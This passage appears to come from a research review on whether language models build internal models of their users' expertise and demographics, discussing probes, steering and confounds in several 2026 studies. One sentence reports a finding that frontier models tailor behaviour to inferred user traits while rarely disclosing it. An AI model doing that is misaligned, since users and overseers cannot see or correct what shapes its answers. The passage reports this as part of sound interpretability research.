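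In the steering test, the model answered 30 questions twice, steered once towards a user with a college education and once towards a user with some schooling. GPT-4 then judged which answer was meant for which user. It got every pair right when the steering direction came from the control probe and 87% of pairs right when it came from the reading probe, even though the reading probe was more accurate (0.96 against 0.93). A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how strongly its direction affects the answers.

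Steering could change what the model said was true as well as its style. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When Chen and colleagues steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. But the test for education doesn't show whether the answers assumed different levels of knowledge, because GPT-4 could have matched the answers to users by vocabulary or by the activities recommended.

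### How much the wording gives away

Someone asked to play a college graduate may mention a thesis or a campus, and a classifier can learn to recognise such words without a language model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the same conversations using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short character strings.

| Characteristic | Always guessing the commonest group | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
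| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Using only the wording of the users' messages gave accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98, about the same as the reading probes and slightly higher than the control probes.

Some of the clues may have had little to do with the users' characteristics. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's habits in role-play. This test covered the three characteristics other than education, because all the released education data came from GPT-3.5. Education may have the same problem. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 couldn't conclusively determine a user's education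 from these conversations unless somebody stated it, yet a classifier that counts words was right 97% of the time.

Chen and colleagues found that their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But the last token's activations can only gain information about earlier messages as they pass through the layers, so accuracy would probably rise with depth even if the activations contained nothing beyond the wording.

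Garg also re-examined probes that detect whether a statement is true, and these did pass this kind of test. After training on statements that compare numbers, the truth probes judged Spanish–English translations with an accuracy of 0.97, while a classifier trained on the wording of the same statements did no better than chance (0.49). The user probes have no comparable result. Garg concludes that the user probes' accuracies can't show whether a user model exists, because the role-played users wrote the answer into the conversation.

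The steering results survive this objection. The question stays the same while the researchers steer, so its wording can't explain why the two answers differ, and Garg's method doesn't test whether a model uses what a probe finds. But the steering results support a narrower claim, because it's unclear what the direction represents. A probe trained on role-played graduates may have found the style of conversation that GPT-3.5 gives to graduates. Steering the model in that direction would then make it answer as if it were in such a conversation, which is roughly what the question view predicts. The Hawaii answer is harder to attribute to style, but tight budgets and connecting flights may often appear together in training text.

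Chen and colleagues also used a strong push, applying it at ten layers and repeating it throughout the answer. This can show what effect a direction can have on the model's output, but not how much the direction matters without steering.

### Users who describe themselves and users who don't

Role-played conversations contain many more clues about the user than a typical first question does. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what three small open models infer about users from less artificial text. They used about 27,000 real conversations from WildChat and 31,000 prompts written to get around models' safety training. After each one, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, varying the phrasing and the order of the options. They call the resulting probabilities the model's beliefs, though these may not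 be true of the user.

The questions covered 13 characteristics, but not expertise in a subject. The closest were education (school or university) and the complexity of the user's reasoning (simple, moderate or sophisticated).

For comparison, Holmov and colleagues began ordinary requests with a statement about the user, such as "I don't have much money". They trained one set of probes on the statements and another on the beliefs formed in natural text, then tested each set on both. The scores below are averages over the 13 characteristics, where 1 is perfect and about 0.34 is chance.

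| Probes trained on | Tested on stated characteristics | Tested on natural text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated characteristics | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Beliefs in natural text | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

Probes that recognised stated characteristics almost perfectly were barely better than chance at predicting what the model would say about a user who hadn't described themselves. Part of the drop could come from the mix of users, since the statements covered each option far more evenly than natural text does. But a second measure, which is less sensitive to the mix, was still only 0.65 or 0.66 (0.5 is chance), so the probes seem to transfer only weakly from one case to the other.

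This makes it harder to draw conclusions from how models respond when users state their profession. A model may write differently for someone who says "I'm a nurse", and its activations may clearly represent that statement, but the model may not form the same kind of representation for a nurse who just asks a question.

Holmov and colleagues also tried to change the model's beliefs about the user. They compressed the activations at the end of each conversation into 128 numbers, chosen so that a second copy of the model, given the numbers but not the conversation, would give the same answers about the user. They then altered these numbers. The table shows the share of the model's answers about the user that changed to the intended option.

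| Model | Steering with the 128 numbers | Steering the ordinary activations | Random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The random directions served as a control, and on Qwen they changed more than a quarter of the answers. The learned directions did much better but weren't very selective. When Holmov and colleagues changed Llama's representation of one characteristic, an average of 37% of its answers about the other characteristics changed too.

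These results concern a model's answers to questions about the user. The paper also gives examples in which steering changed a film recommendation or the main character of a story, but it doesn't measure the level of explanations.

### The average user

In the same experiments, Holmov and colleagues decoded a "default user" from the common centre of the compressed activations for different conversations. The activations were very similar, with an average cosine similarity to that centre of 0.89 to 0.92, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. The default user was decoded as a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions. Only the good intentions came with high confidence.

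This may not be evidence that the model represents an average reader, because any collection of activations has a centre, and activations in this type of model tend to cluster whatever the text is about. Holmov and colleagues add that the conversations they used probably shaped the result. The model's state after a single question with no personal details would be a better candidate for the default, and it could be far from the centre of thousands of conversations.

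When asked about the user's education, Llama favoured "university" over "school" for 94% of the conversations. If that assumption affects its explanations, Llama would write for university-educated readers almost regardless of who asked, and its successors might do the same. That would be consistent with how difficult many default answers are to read. But the question had no "unknown" option, which GPT-4o often chose when Cao and Huang offered it, so the 94% may only mean that Llama picks "university" when it has to choose.

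Asking models about their users can also miss estimates that the models use but don't mention. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026), cited by Holmov and colleagues, found that leading models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is, but rarely mention it.

### Recovering real people's education

A model's belief about the user can affect its explanation even if the belief is wrong, but it helps the model adapt only if it roughly matches the real differences between users. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested this with PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations with people who reported their own characteristics. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to classify each user's education as low, middle or high. The model scored 33.0 out of 100, compared with 33.3 for random guessing and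 59.7 for always naming the most common level.

Kimi did better at identifying whether the user was a native speaker of English (70.4, against 58.9 for always choosing the more common answer). A person's command of English affects nearly every sentence they write, but a graduate and a school leaver can ask for holiday advice in the same words.

The information might have been in the activations even though Kimi couldn't report it. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore trained probes on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For education on PRISM, the Gemma probes did no better than guessing when all the education levels were included. The task was easier with two equally large and clearly different groups, such as people with a graduate degree and people with no more than secondary school. Even then, the best probes for any characteristic scored only about 0.70, where guessing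 would score about 0.50, far below the 0.96 for role-played users.

A model might estimate a user's expertise in a particular subject well even if it can't infer their education, such as whether they went to university. GPT-4.1 estimated the expertise of the students in ExPerT fairly well, using their earlier ratings.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured what affected the models' advice by asking a question after each PRISM conversation, such as what salary to ask for. The table shows how much Gemma's average recommended salary differed between two users.

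| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier conversations on the same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Earlier conversations on different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

A difference in topic added between $173 and $194 to the gap in recommended salaries, while a difference in group added at most $25. Some topics were also more common in some groups. Younger people, for example, talked about job searches more often, and those conversations led to lower recommended salaries. A model can therefore treat groups differently without identifying who belongs to them.

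Of the evidence from inside or outside the models, this best supports the question view, because what the user had been talking about mattered more than who they were. But the answers were salaries or a single "yes" or "no". No one has tested whether a chat about luxury travel also changes the level of a later explanation.

### A direction for expertise

Education is at best a stand-in for expertise. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for expertise itself in three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They wrote one set of sentences that an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another for novices, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Subtracting the average activations for the novice sentences from those for the expert ones gives a direction, e. A new message's expertise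 score is how far the activations of its last token lie along that direction:

expertise score = h · e ÷ (length of e)

The researchers then combined questions from 20 occupations with a statement of the user's job. Sometimes the job matched the question, as when a developer asked about code, and sometimes it came from an unrelated field. The matching job gave a higher score for nearly all the occupations. The models' activations therefore reflected whether the job was relevant to the question, and not only a general impression that someone with a profession is educated.

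A simpler possibility is that the score partly measures how well the two halves of the message fit together. A question about code followed by "I'm a developer" is more coherent than the same question followed by "I'm a chef". A control with a novice in the relevant field, such as a developer in their first week, would help separate coherence from expertise.

Steering towards expertise raised the reading level of the answers, and steering away from expertise lowered it. Fuentes and Mueller measured reading level as the average of the Flesch-Kincaid grade and the Dale-Chall score, so the result is mainly about readability. The sample answers suggest that the assumed reader sometimes changed too. When a developer asked Llama what to put in a first pull request (a proposal to change a project's code), the answer steered away from expertise began by defining a pull request. The other two answers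 didn't define the term.

In another sample, though, the answer steered towards expertise used more technical words but still gave advice for a beginner. A developer asked Gemma-2-2B how to understand someone else's code, and the answer advised them to start with the basics and make sure they understood fundamental concepts such as data structures. Fuentes and Mueller capped the answers at 100 tokens, so the samples contain only the opening lines of each answer.

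The direction may also represent something broader than the user's expertise. Fuentes and Mueller gave the models CVs and asked whether to hire the candidates. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 49.6% of them without steering, 74.6% when steered towards expertise and 24.8% when steered away from it. The candidates were not the users, so the direction seems to concern the competence of whoever is under discussion. It also resembled the directions for several other qualities that employers value.

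Mentioning the user's age, education or income affected both the expertise score and the reading level of the answer, but mentioning race or gender changed the score with little effect on the reading level. A model can thus hold different estimates of two users' expertise and still explain things to them at the same level, which is a reason for caution about every probe result.

Training after pretraining seems to strengthen the link. Fuentes and Mueller compared the models with their base versions and found that instruction tuning generally raised the expertise scores but kept the groups in much the same order. The differences in reading level between explanations for adults and children, and between those for people with and without a college education, grew considerably. Pretraining may therefore teach the model to associate groups of people with levels of competence, while later training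 teaches it to adjust its explanations to match. If so, raters could influence the level of the explanations even if they had no effect on how the model represents the reader.

### The reader nobody has described

Small open models contain information about their users, and steering can make their answers easier or harder. Nobody has shown that the level of expertise they assume by default depends on that information. Fuentes and Mueller built their steering direction from stated expertise, and Holmov and colleagues found that such statements leave a different trace than natural conversation does. When a user hasn't stated their expertise, the model's activations might represent a particular reader, an average one or none, though the results on topics make an accurate picture of each user unlikely.

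A position halfway along an expertise direction could mean that the model represents an intermediate reader, or that it treats a novice and an expert as equally likely. A probe with five separate levels could distinguish these cases. It should give a high probability to one level if the model represents a particular reader, and spread the probability over several if the model is uncertain. The probabilities should also shift more in the uncertain case when the user adds a weak cue.

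The probe would have to detect the user's knowledge rather than their vocabulary. Researchers could write pairs of conversations that use equally plain words and end with the same question, but differ in whether the user earlier described a mechanism correctly. They could train the probe on conversations about medicine and test it on ones about car engines, where a classifier based on wording, like Garg's, should fail. They could then apply the probe to questions that contain no information about the user.

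A swap would show whether the default depends on what the probe finds. Researchers would ask a model the same question in plain and in technical words, then copy only the expertise part of the activations from the technical version into the plain one before the model answers. They would count the terms that each answer leaves undefined:

share of the effect that passes through the estimate = (plain after swap − plain) ÷ (technical − plain)

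Suppose the answer to the plain question has two undefined terms, the answer to the technical question has seven, and the answer to the plain question has six after the swap. The share is (6 − 2) ÷ (7 − 2), or 80%, so technical wording would raise the level mostly by changing the model's estimate of the reader. A share near zero would mean that the wording sets the level independently of that estimate, which is the question view. Swaps of the same size in random directions would show how much the number of undefined terms changes just from disturbing the model.

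The experiment requires access to a model's activations. Outside researchers could run it on open models, but only the companies that develop ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could run it on those models.
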